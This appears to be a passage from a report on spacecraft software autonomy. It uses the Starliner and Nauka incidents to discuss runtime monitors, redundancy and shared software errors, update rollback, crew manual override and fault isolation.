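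The Starliner capsule undocked, left orbit and landed automatically in September 2024, with controllers ready to send commands if necessary. The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024) reports that controllers had disabled the software that shuts off faulty thrusters. Two thrusters on the service module ran hotter than expected during the deorbit burn, and NASA did not immediately know whether the disabled software would have shut them off. The capsule also had trouble finding GPS signals after re-entry.

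A thruster on the capsule itself also failed, but a backup took over. NASA officials said that the astronauts would have been safe aboard. But according to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), NASA's later investigation found that losing the backup as well would have killed the crew.

| Event | Main cause | Who or what intervened | Would an isolated craft have survived? |
|---|---|---|---|
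| Starliner, 2019 | Wrong clock and valve map | Engineers and controllers | Probably not |
| Nauka, 2021 | Mistaken command to fire thrusters | Station software, then controllers | Uncertain |
| Starliner's arrival, 2024 | Overheated thrusters | Crew and controllers | Perhaps, but probably without docking |
| Starliner's return, 2024 | Failed capsule thruster | Automatic backup, after changes by the ground | Yes, with those changes |

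The return is good evidence that software can fly a damaged capsule home. But engineers had spent the summer testing thrusters on the ground and deciding which protections to turn off. The return would have been harder if the capsule had needed to leave at once, with its original settings.

In February 2026, NASA classified Starliner's crewed flight as a mishap of the most serious class. Emily B (2026) reports in *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* that the next flight, planned for January 2027, will carry only cargo.

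These events cannot give a failure rate for automated spacecraft, because they came to attention when something went wrong. They do show that tests before launch missed serious errors and that people on the ground were still providing much of the protection.

### Computers and sensors

Spacecraft computers limit both the software and the checks on it. A planner that usually finishes in two seconds may occasionally need several minutes, because some scheduling problems are much harder than others. Programs can also run more slowly in orbit than on the ground, as they did in the water-analyser trial. Engineers must therefore set a deadline and give the software a safe fallback if it misses that deadline, such as the simulated habitat's ranked list of equipment.

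A monitor that runs on the same computer as the program it checks uses computing resources that the program also needs. According to Dabney and colleagues, building the monitor into the program gives the monitor access to the most data but may disturb the program. A monitor on a separate processor can avoid this, but it can check only the data that passes between computers.

Important checks need a separate sensor as well as separate software, because more processing power would not make up for missing measurements or for a faulty sensor shared by the controller and its monitor.

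### Errors that backups share, and updates

Spare computers protect well against broken hardware. If each of three computers has a 1% chance of failing in a given period, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is 1 in a million. But if all three run the same program, an error in it may stop them all at once. A 1 in 1,000 chance of such an error would make the risk of losing all three about 1,000 times as large.

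One remedy is a backup with different software, preferably much simpler. Even then, both programs can fail if their developers worked from the same mistaken requirement. If a second program on Starliner had also read the rocket's clock 11 hours early, it would have missed the burn too.

Engineers can send corrections during a flight, as they did to save Starliner in 2019. But an update can introduce a new error, and if that error disables the radio, the spacecraft cannot receive another correction. As a sensible precaution, the spacecraft can keep the old version in protected memory and return to it if no valid command arrives within, say, two days. The software must then allow for planned gaps in communication. Otherwise a ship at Mars would discard a good update whenever the Sun blocked its signal for more than two days.

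### Manual control

NASA's human-rating rules set the conditions a spacecraft must meet before it carries astronauts. The crew must be able to override automatic functions, unless doing so would itself cause a catastrophe, and to control the spacecraft's attitude and flight path by hand. Starliner's approach in 2024 is a strong argument for such rules, because the crew could control the capsule when its automatic system could not.

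Manual control also requires more testing. If either the crew or the software can control each of ten functions, there are 1,024 ways to divide authority between them. The software must also resume safely from whatever state the crew leaves the spacecraft in. On an empty spacecraft, the nearest equivalent to manual control is a command from the ground, which can't help during a long period without contact.

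Crews may also trust the software too much to use an override. Frank reports that astronauts on the ISS trusted the software's recommendations a lot and were likely to follow them. Jones and colleagues distinguish a "trusted" system, which has met someone's threshold for confidence, from a "trustworthy" one, which ought to meet it. Engineers should therefore not count the astronauts' trust as evidence that the software is trustworthy.

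### Making the problem smaller

Much of this difficulty depends on the spacecraft's design. Badger and colleagues consider it most important to work out early how the subsystems depend on one another. They also recommend simple, tightly controlled interfaces and equipment that fails slowly enough for people to respond.

If engineers divided 5,000 faults into ten groups of 500, with no group able to affect another, the number of pairs to consider would fall from 12.5 million to about 1.25 million. Each group would also be easier to model and prove things about. Separating faults this way is a better use of effort than trying to test every combination in a design without this separation.

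The groups have to be truly separate, however. Nauka had its own computers and no command link through the station, yet its thrusters turned the whole station. Faults can also spread from one subsystem to another through power, heat and air. Even a simple interface can be unsafe. Starliner needed only the time from its rocket to set its clock, but it read the time at the wrong moment.

Slower failures give people more time to respond, but the fault remains until they fix it. At the station's average rate, there is about a 9% chance of another urgent anomaly during 21 days without contact. The software must then handle the second fault on a spacecraft already weakened by the first, the kind of case that procedures written for a single failure don't cover. Spare equipment can make this safer, but it adds mass and more parts that can fail.
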